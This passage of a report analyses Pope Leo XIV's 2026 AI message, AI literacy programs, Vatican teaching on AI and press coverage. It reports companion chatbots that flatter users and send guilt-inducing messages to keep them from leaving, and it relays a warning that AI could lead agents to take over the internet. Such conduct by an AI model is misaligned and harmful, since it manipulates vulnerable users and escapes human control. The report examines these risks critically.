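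## Cooperation and education: what the message asks and what has been done

The second and third pillars of Leo XIV's message, cooperation and education, are meant for problems that no company or parliament can solve alone. For example, a link to the original article helps a reporter only if the newspaper allows it, the AI company displays it and the reader clicks on it.

### Who should cooperate

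The message has one short paragraph on cooperation. Leo XIV writes that no sector can steer digital innovation by itself, and he wants technology companies, lawmakers, creative businesses, universities, artists, journalists and educators to build "informed and responsible digital citizenship" together. He doesn't say who should convene them or what they should agree on. Parents are missing from the list, but in his May encyclical he asked families, schools and policymakers to form an "educational alliance for the digital age", according to Guzik's *Pope Leo calls for ‘educational alliance’ on AI* (2026).

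On 21 May 2026, four days after World Communications Day, the Vatican brought many of these groups together for a conference at the Pontifical Urbaniana University in Rome. One speaker was Daniel Dzuban of Sony, acting chair of the coalition behind the C2PA standard for provenance data, according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Think, collaborate, learn* (2026). De Carvalho's *Analyzing AI's impact on media, communities and inequalities* (2026) reports that in the morning session Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, talked about people who had lost touch with reality through relationships with chatbots. In the same session, Eli Pariser, who runs a nonprofit for digital public spaces, argued that engineers can make AI "parasitic or pro-social".

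Other speakers asked who gets to take part. Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a Mexican media scholar, described a chatbot that couldn't write anything in Mixe, an indigenous language with more than 100,000 speakers. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said the real inequality was between people who can shape AI and people who can't. Their concern goes further than the message, in which Leo wants marginalized people to learn about AI but doesn't ask anyone to include them in designing it. Neither account of the conference mentions a commitment by any company.

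Leo approved a permanent Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence inside the Vatican on 3 May, and the Vatican announced it on 16 May. *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) lists four dicasteries and three pontifical academies as members. One member coordinates the work for a year at a time, helping the others share information about their AI projects and about policies for using AI within the Holy See. The decree doesn't give the commission power to make binding rules.

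The commission's members discussed a survey of existing projects, guidelines for the Holy See and a website at their first meeting on 17 June, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). Nearly six months later, the guidelines and website were still to come. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, who coordinates the commission, said in an interview published on 6 December that it was "just getting started". The commission meets about once a month. Czerny now also hopes to propose guidelines for dioceses to help their administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well.

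### What Leo wants people to learn

Leo's curriculum, meant for schools at every level and for older and marginalized adults, is fairly specific:

- treating AI systems as tools, and checking the sources they provide against something else
- judging whether a source is trustworthy and whose interests lie behind the choice of information
- knowing how feeds select content, how AI bias works and what psychological mechanisms are involved
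- understanding how the AI economy works and how it might change
- using security settings and complaint procedures, and protecting one's photos, face and voice from fraud, bullying and deepfakes

Leo also wants "humanistic and cultural education". The most useful lesson for a teenager with a companion app may be how the company behind it makes money. If she knows that the company earns more when she stays, she is more likely to guess why the app's character pleads with her not to leave.

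Leo compares digital literacy with the basic literacy that he says the industrial revolution required. English history makes the comparison less encouraging. Factories spread from the late eighteenth century, but Parliament didn't provide for elementary schools throughout the country until 1870 or make attendance compulsory until 1880. Many mill workers could do their jobs without reading, and the historian Michael Sanderson argued in 1972 that literacy had fallen in Lancashire, the center of the cotton industry, as the mills grew.

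The Factory Act of 1833 shortened the working day for mill children, which reading had not done for anyone. It limited the younger ones to nine hours and made them attend school for two hours a day. Lawmakers at the time saw schooling and rules for mill owners as parts of one remedy, which is close to what Leo proposes.

### Lessons in Catholic schools

Leo received the conference participants on 22 May and told them that lessons in using digital media should also teach the truth about God and human beings, according to the Holy See Press Office. He wanted young people to learn to use technology in moderation and to fit it into a Christian way of life.

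An atheist could teach everything on the January list, and a French state school could use it, but the school couldn't teach the truth about God as Catholics understand it. Leo's addition of that truth follows naturally from his view that faces are sacred because God made them. But if he meant it for every school, cooperation with governments would be much harder. More likely he was describing what Catholics should teach in their own schools, since he had just been speaking of the Church's mission.

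Some Catholic schools have started teaching students about AI. In the United States, dioceses across the country use a "Catholic Companion Framework" for new technology, developed by Meaghan Crowley-Sullivan of Loyola Marymount University, according to OSV News' *AI in the Catholic Classroom* (2026). In the Diocese of Arlington, Virginia, which has 51 schools and almost 13,000 students, pupils up to eighth grade learn about AI but don't log in to ChatGPT. Some of the diocese's high school teachers have gone back to essays on paper, while others show students how to use AI responsibly. The Alliance for Catholic Education, at the University of Notre Dame, acknowledges that a classroom-ready curriculum needs more work and has invited teachers to send in lesson plans.

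*Expanding AI literacy to Catholic-school classrooms nationwide* (Cola, 2026) announced the largest program, in which Google and the National Catholic Educational Association offered AI training in April 2026 to 140,000 American educators, who teach 1.6 million students. No diocese could manage cooperation between sectors on this scale. Cola, who works for Google, mentions the foundations of AI and ways to save time on administration. Google is probably not the best source for a critical lesson on how AI companies make money.

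### What governments have started

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The framework describes 19 competences, grouped under engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it (European Commission, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft.

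Much of the framework resembles Leo's message. It calls for pupils to learn that AI systems aren't human, that they can't replace human care or relationships, and that refusing to use them can be a responsible choice. Some of its activities need no computer. Rowe names bias, privacy and environmental impact among the ethical questions, but not the business models Leo wants pupils to understand.

No country has to adopt the framework, but the OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in PISA 2029, the next round of its international tests of 15-year-olds, according to Media & Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework*. Governments pay close attention to their PISA rankings, so the test may influence lessons more than the framework does.

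Estonia has moved unusually fast. Its AI Leap program aims to train 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers in two years, in a country of 1.36 million people (Euronews, 2026). In its first year, the program reached 99 percent of upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students, but it left out primary schools pending research on the likely effects, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

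Students had a learning app that asks questions instead of giving answers. Apolitical's *AI Leap* (2026) reports that two months after the app's national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of them used it each week. Those weekly users were fewer than one in five of the students in the program. In testing, students liked being asked questions, but Apolitical had no results yet on whether they learned more.

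England is moving more slowly. Its new national curriculum will put more emphasis on media and digital literacy, but schools won't start teaching it until September 2028, according to the Education Hub's *What you need to know about the changes to the national curriculum* (2025). That is almost six years after ChatGPT's release. In China, the education ministry requires AI lessons within the information technology curriculum, a teacher at a Beijing primary school told Michigan Public (2026). One of her pupils had already made a poster with an image generator. Leo's phrase "at all levels" leaves open whether small children should use AI, as in Beijing, or only learn about it, as in Arlington.

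Nearly all this work is for schools. Parishes could do more for the older adults Leo also mentions, since many of them still go to Mass and few will take a computing class.

### Whether lessons against misinformation work

Researchers have tested lessons about false news much more than lessons about chatbots. In 2024 Huang, Jia and Yu pooled the results of 49 experiments, which had about 81,000 participants in total. Media literacy teaching improved resilience to misinformation by 0.60 standard deviations, which places the average person who was taught above about 73 percent of the comparison group. The effect on belief in false claims alone was smaller, at 0.27. Courses with several sessions worked better than single lessons.

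Two trials in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that longer courses work better. In the first, which Sumitra Badrinathan published in 2021, an hour of teaching at home did not make people better at recognizing false stories on average. Badrinathan and other researchers then worked with a state agency on a trial with 13,500 students in 583 villages, some of whom took a four-month course on health misinformation. Those students became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement was still present four months after the course. It extended to political claims, which the course hadn't covered, and the students' parents improved too. The two trials taught different people about different subjects, so length may not explain the whole difference, but the second is the best evidence that the education Leo calls for can work in ordinary schools.

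Older people can also learn. Moore and Hancock reported in 2022 that 143 older Americans judged 64 percent of headlines correctly before an online course and 85 percent after it, while a comparison group hardly changed. But the participants had chosen to take the course, so they were probably keener to learn than most.

*Inoculation* is a quicker method. It shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique, such as a false choice between two options, and explains the trick before they encounter it elsewhere. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos that did this as YouTube advertisements in 2022. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percent better at recognizing the technique, a small gain, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. Maertens and colleagues found in 2025 that the protection from texts and videos could last about a month, while that from games faded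 sooner. Reminders made the effects last longer.

Lessons can also make people doubt true stories. Hoes and colleagues found this in 2024 for several common methods, including media literacy tips, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The harm can be larger than it looks because most news is true. Suppose a woman sees 95 true headlines and 5 false ones, and a lesson cuts the share she believes from 40 to 20 percent for false headlines and from 80 to 75 percent for true ones. She then believes one fewer false headline but rejects about five more true ones.

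Leo counts growing mistrust among the harms of disinformation, so he should want courses that also teach people what to trust. One promising method is *lateral reading*, in which pupils leave an unfamiliar website and look up what others say about it. Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons on it with 499 American high school students and reported in 2022 that those who took the lessons became better at judging sources. Lateral reading is also a practical way to follow Leo's advice to check what AI systems provide.

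### Whether knowing it is a machine prevents attachment

Leo hopes literacy will help people resist the "anthropomorphizing tendencies" of AI and treat it as a tool. The oldest evidence is discouraging. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that turned people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Kirk's trial produced similarly discouraging evidence some sixty years later.

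What people believe about a chatbot's purpose may matter more than being reminded that it is software. In 2023 Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot after telling them that it had caring motives, manipulative ones or none. People who expected care found it more trustworthy and empathetic. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in 2025 that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. Neither study followed people for months, so they don't show that a course would prevent dependence. But they suggest that a lesson on why a company made its chatbot affectionate would do more good than another reminder. Schools could use inoculation by showing pupils the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected.

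### Who carries the burden

Teaching users to protect themselves can also relieve companies of too much responsibility. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and the media, called media literacy "everyone's favourite solution to the problems of regulation" in the title of a 2018 essay. A government can announce a school program without fighting the industry, and can blame the teaching if children still get hurt. The women whose photographs Grok altered to undress them had posted ordinary pictures and did not need a lesson in privacy settings. xAI could have stopped its software from making the altered images.

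Leo writes that "no one can elude personal responsibility for the future we are building", but he says that responsibility depends on a person's role. Without that qualification, a company could use the sentence as an excuse. He addresses platform heads, developers and lawmakers before schools, though he doesn't say what should happen when a company fails to do its part. Some of these duties are also harder to carry out than others. A 14-year-old has to remember what he was taught every time a chatbot shows him messages urging him to stay, perhaps late at night when he is unhappy, whereas the company can remove those messages for all its users with one update.

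## Vatican teaching on AI before and after the message

Leo XIV's January 2026 message introduced to Vatican teaching the idea that companies should answer for how affectionate their chatbots are. Earlier Vatican texts had covered much of the rest. Pope Francis had discussed deepfakes, online bubbles and field reporting in his World Communications Day message two years earlier, and two dicasteries had written about imitated empathy in 2025. Leo returned to the subject in his first encyclical, where he was milder about chatbots but sterner about AI as a whole.

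In his message of 24 January 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, Francis asked how people can stay fully human while AI changes how they communicate. A year later, the Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of 117 paragraphs, with Francis's approval.

Leo signed the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). It has 245 numbered points (LaPresse, 2026) and about 42,000 words (Villanova University, *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical*, 2026), which makes it some twenty times as long as the January message.

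| Subject | Francis, 2024 | *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | Leo, January 2026 | Leo, May to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated empathy | Not discussed | Only a simulation; nobody may pass AI off as a person | Entertaining but deceptive | "At times genuinely helpful" |
| Power of a few | A select few could condition other people's thought | Companies could manipulate consciences | Their systems could influence behavior and rewrite history | AI must be "disarmed" |
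| Law | A binding international treaty | Rules on accountability, misinformation and surveillance | Protection from attachment to chatbots | A slowdown and independent oversight |
| Catastrophe | Set the predictions aside | Take the danger from AI weapons seriously | Not discussed | Take the experts' concerns seriously |

### What Leo took over from Francis

Francis called social media the first wave of AI and generative AI the second. Leo's message follows the same order, which may explain why he treats chatbots as a continuation of social media feeds. Francis also warned about "echo chambers" and groupthink. He remembered reporters injured or killed at work, and wrote that AI should support journalism on the ground rather than replace it. Leo raises the same concerns when he describes bubbles of easy consensus and a crisis in field reporting.

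Francis mentioned that he had been the subject of deepfakes. (In March 2023 an AI-generated picture of him in a white puffer coat had fooled many people.) He wrote that the technology of simulation "becomes perverse when it distorts our relationship with others and with reality". In 2025 the two dicasteries quoted the end of that sentence in their paragraphs on deepfakes, where they argued that fake media wear away the trust a society depends on. In January Leo used the heading "simulating relationships and reality" and dealt with relationships first, extending an idea that had begun with fake pictures to simulated friendships.

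Towards the end of his message, Francis asked eleven questions and left them unanswered. He asked, for example, how to make platforms accept responsibility for content as editors do, and how to show whether a video portrays an event or simulates it. He also worried about search engines that can celebrate or cancel people, "histories and cultures". Leo turned several of these questions into instructions. He told media companies to mark AI-made content and protect authorship, and he told platform heads to look beyond profit. Leo's fear that AI could rewrite history is a stronger form of Francis's worry about search engines.

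Francis wanted governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. Leo's January message, addressed to national lawmakers and international regulators, doesn't mention one. The Council of Europe had opened such a treaty for signature in September 2024, but it exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

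### Why the Vatican denies that AI can feel empathy

Leo asserts in January that chatbots only imitate feelings, and paragraph 61 of the Vatican note explains why. The dicasteries write that emotions are more than facial expressions or phrases produced in response to a prompt. Emotions are part of how a whole person relates to the world and to his or her own life, and the body has a central role in them. The dicasteries add that empathy requires recognizing someone else as unique and understanding even that person's silences. On this view, AI can produce only the outward signs of empathy because it has no body or life of its own.

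The argument is weakest on the body. A robot with cameras, touch sensors and a battery to keep charged would have a body of sorts, and the dicasteries don't explain why that wouldn't be enough. They would probably answer that a human being is a union of body and soul, as they write earlier in the note, but this will persuade only people who believe in souls. They also write in paragraph 32 that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships. "Currently" suggests that a later system might, which the rest of the note seems to rule out.

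The dicasteries say that people should never misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so to commit fraud is a grave wrong. They also consider it immoral to use AI to deceive people in education, relationships or sexual matters. They partly blame AI practitioners for blurring the line between people and machines with human-sounding language.

Leo fears that vulnerable people will become too fond of chatbots, while the dicasteries fear that children who are used to chatbots will treat people like chatbots. For example, a girl who gets instant answers from software all afternoon may come to see her teacher as a slower source of answers. This could happen even if she feels no affection for the software, though the note cites no evidence that it does.

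In paragraph 63, the passage closest to Leo's message, the dicasteries acknowledge that some people turn to AI for companionship or emotional bonds, and warn that replacing God and other people with technology puts "a lifeless image" in place of real relationships. They cite Bible passages about idols, including the golden calf. Later in the note, they add that AI may be more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths but could not speak.

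Leo's January message compared AI to a mirror, where earlier Vatican teaching had compared it to an idol. The mirror is a much better comparison for a flattering chatbot, since people worship an idol as something above them. Someone who asks such a chatbot whether to quit his job may get back his own opinion, better worded.

### What was new in January 2026

Leo's early statements as pope stayed close to Francis's. In *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) quoted Francis on AI as "above all else a tool" and cited *Antiqua et Nova* three times. He added that tools get much of their moral force from the intentions of the people who use them. This works well for simple tools like hammers, but a companion app can be designed to keep a lonely man using it against his own interests, even if he opened it with good intentions.

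By November 2025 Leo was paying more attention to the people who make the tools. He told the Builders AI Forum, a meeting of AI developers in Rome, that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". The dicasteries had made a similar point in general terms, writing that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers and owners. In January Leo applied this point to affection, at least in the Italian text, so a company's choices can be criticized even if its users behave sensibly.

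The Vatican had also warned about covert persuasion before the message. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that powerful companies could exercise forms of control "as subtle as they are invasive" and manipulate consciences and elections. The quoted words come from *Christus Vivit*, a 2019 document in which Francis was writing about economic interests in the digital world. In November 2025 Leo told a conference on children and AI that the young are especially vulnerable to manipulation by algorithms that can influence their decisions. His January message added the claim that conversation with a chatbot itself persuades, by adapting to the user.

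Leo's call for rules on emotional attachment to chatbots seems to have no precedent in earlier Vatican teaching. The dicasteries had wanted careful oversight where AI deceives people in their relationships, and Leo asked lawmakers to address attachment too. A rule against deception wouldn't protect people who become attached to a chatbot even though they have been told plainly what it is.

The earlier Vatican note is better on accuracy than Leo's message. It acknowledges that AI can help people understand complex concepts or find sound sources, while Leo concedes much less with his phrase "at best".

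### Imitated empathy in the encyclical

Leo returned to imitated empathy in May, in paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and granted that it can be "at times genuinely helpful". In January he had conceded only that giving chatbots human traits "can be entertaining". The later concession is much bigger because it allows that the imitation itself can do someone good. *Antiqua et Nova* had conceded less than *Magnifica Humanitas*. It described benefits from AI that helps people connect with one another, but not from AI that replaces the other person in a conversation.

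The concession, which readers of the January message would not have expected, brings Leo's position closer to the evidence on short-term loneliness and on chatbots built for treatment.

He also describes the danger differently. In January he focused on what chatbots do to their users, warning that affectionate ones could become "hidden architects of our emotional states". In the encyclical, his main concern is that people will lose the desire for human connection.

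Most of what Leo said in January about chatbots' behavior wouldn't apply to a chatbot that reminds its user it is software, never flatters her and lets her go when she says goodnight. Suppose a widow talks to such a chatbot every night for a year. By the encyclical's standard, it would still have harmed her if she no longer wanted to telephone her sister, but helped her if she telephoned more often because she was less miserable, even though its empathy was imitated in both cases.

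This is a better account of the problem, since it doesn't depend on proving that anyone manipulated her. It also fits Leo's objection to the "world of mirrors", which was about missing out on other people. But it is harder to check. Fang, Zhang and their colleagues measured contact with other people, but someone can see fewer friends and long for them more. Kirk and colleagues asked about desire for an AI companion, which could grow without any loss of interest in people. Researchers would need to ask the same users over several years how much they want human company, and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

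The change also matters for lawmakers. They can ban chatbot messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, or limit how long a child can chat, but they can't make people want friends. If the encyclical is right about the main danger, the rules Leo wanted in January can address only part of it, and families, parishes and neighbors will have to do more.

Whether imitated empathy helps people is a question of fact, so the encyclical's greater authority doesn't settle it. The subject is also less prominent in the encyclical. Affectionate chatbots were one of the main topics of the message, which takes ten minutes to read, while the encyclical addresses imitated empathy in paragraph 100 of 245.

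### Concentrated power and "disarming" AI

Paragraph 100 is part of a passage, paragraphs 95 to 110, about concentrated power, alignment and the need to "disarm" AI. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to have. Leo hadn't raised it in January, but the dicasteries had raised a similar concern in 2025, writing that as models learn more independently, people may become less able to keep them serving human purposes.

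An AI system that ignores everyone's instructions is dangerous, but one that follows its owner's instructions perfectly gives that owner more power. Solving the technical problem of alignment could therefore make the political problem of concentrated power worse. In August, Leo told Catholic legislators that no single ideology or interest should dictate "the values embedded in artificial intelligence systems" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

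When Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May, he said he had deliberately chosen a strong word, "disarm", to attract attention and awaken consciences (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). He said AI has to be freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament and added that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

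The comparison with nuclear energy is useful because it shows that Leo doesn't want to abolish AI, but the one with nuclear weapons is less useful as a guide to policy. Inspectors can count warheads, and only a few governments have any, whereas more than a billion people use AI, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. A country could also destroy all its autonomous weapons and still use software to deny people medical care unfairly, which Leo counts among the things AI must be freed from.

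His examples at the launch were weapons that people can hardly control and biased algorithms that block access to healthcare, jobs and security. He didn't mention chatbots or friendship, but he said that peace is at risk when technology "weakens our critical sense", which connects the January warning about thinking to the new one about war.

Leo said that disarming isn't enough and people must also build. He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he had been a missionary, and the biblical figure Nehemiah, who gathered discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem. He added that the Church has no technical answers and doesn't want to replace experts.

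One of the experts beside him was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research into the inner workings of neural networks. Leo XIV thanked him for coming and, "in the name of the Church", accepted his invitation to "walk together". Four months earlier, Leo had complained about the handful of companies behind AI. Olah is one of the seven founders who together hold the deciding vote at one of those companies. Their appearance together is consistent with January's call for cooperation, which included the technology industry. But appearing with a pope gives a company moral credit, and Leo's address does not mention any promise from Anthropic in return.

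In August, according to Gioino, Leo warned that AI could become a vehicle for "economic colonialism" and leave poor countries dependent on rich ones. January's message has little on this, but Francis had already raised the issue in 2024, when he asked how to make such expensive technology accessible to developing countries. Leo also spoke of "a subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen, and asked for strong laws and independent oversight.

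Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about Leo, told Gioino that popes often highlight parts of an encyclical over the following months because "no one reads a 200-page encyclical". Leo seems to have done this in his August speech. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV warns against AI eroding families and human dignity* reports that he urged his listeners, who were in a position to act, to regulate AI in ways that protect families and fundamental freedoms.

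### Schools, feeds and what people want

The Vatican's view of education has hardly changed. The Church called for students to learn critical thinking in texts from 2024 and 2025, and Leo did the same in his message. *Antiqua et Nova* criticizes many AI systems for giving students answers instead of prompting them to find their own, and it makes transparency the main rule for using AI in schoolwork. It also says AI can be useful for giving students individual attention where teachers are scarce, as long as the students already have a relationship with a teacher.

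*Magnifica Humanitas* covers communication and education in paragraphs 137 to 147. Its main addition is the "educational alliance" with parents. The address of 22 May, published by the Holy See Press Office, had already introduced the topic of religious truth.

The encyclical discusses the attention economy, the business of making money from the time people spend looking at screens, in paragraph 170, seventy paragraphs after the passage on imitated empathy. The January message discussed the two subjects almost side by side. Separating them is an improvement, because a chatbot sold by subscription makes money differently from a feed funded by advertising.

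In January Leo was mostly concerned with how people think and feel, but since May he has also said more about how technology affects what they desire. His main fear about imitated empathy in the encyclical is a loss of desire. In August he accused AI of eroding the family by "flooding young minds with content that distorts desire", which may refer partly to pornography, and by reducing relationships "to data and simulations". A recommendation system can do this without deceiving anyone, by offering something easier than another person.

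At his general audience on 16 September, Leo said that relationships risk becoming more virtual and less personal (Peterson, 2026, *Pope Leo warns technology cannot replace the value of human relationships*). He also warned against getting used to "delegating to algorithms" decisions that belong to the human conscience. One example is in *Antiqua et Nova*, which insists that decisions about a patient's treatment must always remain with a person. Leo also told the audience that differences among people are a source of enrichment, repeating the reason he gave in the message for rejecting the world of mirrors.

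### From catastrophic predictions to experts' warnings

Since 2024, Vatican teaching on AI has changed most clearly on the risk of catastrophe. In his 2024 message, Francis urged people to "set aside catastrophic predictions and their numbing effects". The dicasteries were less dismissive a year later. In their section on warfare, they wrote that some researchers see AI weapons as a threat to humanity's survival and that this danger needs serious attention. Leo XIV left the subject out of his January message and wrote that the task was to guide innovation, not to stop it. According to Winfield's Associated Press report, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, Leo's encyclical called for robust regulation and a slowdown.

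The encyclical's call to slow AI development doesn't contradict the message, because slowing development doesn't mean stopping it. But the encyclical goes further. A company could follow every instruction in the January text, such as labelling its content and making its chatbot less affectionate, and still develop more powerful models as fast as it liked.

On 28 September 2026, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked Leo what countries, especially the United States and China, should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax. Leo answered that the concerns of many AI experts were not "fake news" and that people couldn't "just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". He told the journalists that he still sleeps at night, and Channel NewsAsia's *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026) and The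 Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) reported that he wasn't panicking.

Francis's and Leo's positions are closer than their words suggest. Francis objected to frightening predictions because they numb people, and Leo objects to denial because it lets people do nothing. The situation had also changed by September 2026, when the warnings were coming from people who run AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Winfield, Amodei had said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Leo had asked the industry to be honest about its products, so he could hardly ignore such a warning.

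On the plane, Leo proposed that political leaders, AI leaders and social organizations keep meeting to examine what is happening now and what might come. He did not say what Washington or Beijing should do, and nothing he proposed that day was as specific as Francis's request for a binding treaty.

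## How the press, Catholics and the technology world responded

General news outlets mostly reported Leo XIV's January message as a warning about affectionate chatbots, and a few presented it as advice about girlfriends. Catholic agencies covered more of the message, though they sometimes left out the newest part. Nearly all Catholic commentators approved of it. AI companies seem to have said almost nothing about it.

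### From chatbots to girlfriends

The sentence about chatbots as "hidden architects of our emotional states" accounts for 30 of the roughly 2,000 words in the official English text. Lamb opened his CNN report with the idea, warning readers about a chatbot that becomes more than a friend or, worse, an emotional crutch. WIBC, an American radio station, quoted the sentence before anything else. Catholic Online's *Pope Leo XIV Warns That Affectionate AI Chatbots Threaten Human Dignity* credited CNN for the pope's words, which were also available on the Vatican's website.

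Other outlets recast the chatbots as romantic partners. International Business Times UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns AI Lovers Will 'Invade And Occupy' Human Intimacy* presented the message as an attack on "counterfeit romance". OutKick's *The Pope Says You Should Stop Talking To Your AI Girlfriend* expressed hope that Leo might get people dating again, and credited the *Daily Mail* for its main quotation.

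Leo XIV does not mention girlfriends, lovers or young men. His one reference to "young people" is about teaching them to think critically. The romantic reading probably comes from the word "intimacy". The Italian text from the Holy See Press Office says chatbots can occupy "la sfera dell'intimità delle persone", meaning people's private inner lives, which include much more than romance. The difference matters because a parent who reads about AI girlfriends has little reason to worry about a homework assistant, but Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

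### What the reports left out

Catholic News Service opened its report with human voices, talents and creativity, and did not mention affectionate chatbots until more than halfway through. In her report for OSV News, Guzik called the message "programmatic" and did not quote the sentence CNN used to open its story.

| Subject in the message | Lamb | WIBC | International Business Times UK | Catholic News Service | Guzik |
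|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Affectionate" chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laws on attachment to chatbots | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Feeds that reward quick emotion | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfakes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| False answers from AI | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Control by a handful of companies | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI literacy | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

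CNN had good reason to choose the call for laws on emotional attachment, which was new in Vatican teaching. Catholic News Service covered the most subjects of the five reports but left out that call and didn't mention lawmakers. None of the three general reports mentions God, so someone who read only CNN wouldn't learn why Leo thinks a human face is sacred.

Lamb, WIBC and Guzik all recalled Leo's meeting with Megan Garcia, whose son's death made the warning concrete. Guzik added that Garcia had prayed during the conclave for a pope who would see unregulated AI as a threat to the Church's mission. But she also wrote of Garcia's son, as fact, that a chatbot "groomed him into suicide". Garcia alleged this in her lawsuit, which the companies settled before any court ruled on the claim. WIBC was more careful and attributed the claim to the lawsuit.

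### Wrong dates and invented quotations

WIBC mistook Saturday 24 January, the day the Vatican released the message, for the World Day of Social Communications. International Business Times UK and OutKick wrote as if Leo had spoken at the World Day, which was still nearly four months away. Catholic News Agency had made a similar mistake in *Catholics must respond to AI threat to authentic, human communication, Vatican says* (2025), writing that the Church celebrates the day every year on 24 January.

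WIBC also merged two of Leo's requests, one about emotional attachment to chatbots and one about "false, manipulative or misleading content". It reported that he wants safeguards against "emotional, deceptive, or manipulative relationships".

Some outlets printed quotations that Leo never wrote. OutKick quoted him as saying, "Technology must serve the human person, not replace it." That line is the headline of a Vatican News story, which CathNews listed under related coverage, and somebody evidently mistook a fair summary for the pope's own words. International Business Times UK added a sentence about "echo chambers" to a genuine quotation about algorithms, inside the same quotation marks. The addition is close to Leo's meaning, since he writes about bubbles.

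The most serious case of misquotation appeared in *La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana*, an Italian Catholic news site. In *Leone XIV mette in guardia sull’IA che erode l’amore autentico*, Ciacci (2026) quotes Leo as calling chatbots used for emotional support "intimità digitale che erode la capacità umana di amore autentico" (digital intimacy that erodes the human capacity for authentic love). Neither "intimità digitale" nor "amore autentico" occurs in the Italian original of the message. A second phrase that Ciacci puts in quotation marks, about the "essential dimensions of human communication", is also missing.

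Ciacci may have been working from English, since he linked to an English page on the Vatican News website and gave the title as *Preservare* rather than *Custodire*. But the phrase about love isn't in the official English either. He builds an argument on that phrase, writing that Leo's talk of eroded love is no surprise when teenagers learn that the ideal partner never contradicts or disappoints them. He could have made the same argument from the "world of mirrors", which Leo did write about.

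### What Catholics did with the message

Several Catholic outlets let readers judge the whole text. Otamendi (2026), in *What does the Pope propose in the face of the risks*, wrote that reducing it to three paragraphs would be "a fraud" and offered twelve ideas along with the full message. InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV issues a message for the digital age* (2026) printed all of it after a neutral introduction. (In InfoVaticana's English, Leo wants people to understand the AI economy's "budgets". The Italian word means "assumptions", and the Spanish *presupuestos* can mean either.)

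Sister Hosea Rupprecht of the Daughters of St. Paul explained the message through her attempt to learn American Sign Language. Rupprecht (2026) writes that an app taught her vocabulary, but she understood the language more deeply only after she joined a signing practice group. The example supports Leo's view that technology is useful but can't replace meeting people. It also shows a limit of his emphasis on the voice, since signers converse with their hands and faces. Canada's *Catholic Register* published her piece as a follow-up to its reporting on "AI Jesus", a chatbot it called idolatrous.

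Archbishop Eamon Martin of Armagh, the head of the Catholic Church in Ireland, applied the message beyond AI, to the way the Church itself treats people. *AI cannot replace humanity, conscience, truth, Irish archbishop says* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) describes his reflection of 15 May, in which he wrote that a person is someone with a face and a voice before being a statistic, "a complainant, or a 'case'". He included "the face of the abused" among the faces that the Church must keep in view. Martin was probably thinking of how the Irish Church had failed abuse victims by handling them as cases.

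In India, the Jesuit activist Cedric Prakash (2026) used the message to challenge Catholic communicators. He asked how many of them had written about a revision of the electoral rolls that he says is disenfranchising millions of legitimate citizens, or had taken a stand on the treatment of minorities. Leo mentions neither subject, but he wants journalists to gather facts where events happen. Prakash's account of the message is unreliable in two places. He blames AI for the polarization that Leo attributes to social media algorithms, and he says Leo accepts that innovation cannot be stopped, whereas Leo writes that stopping it is not the task.

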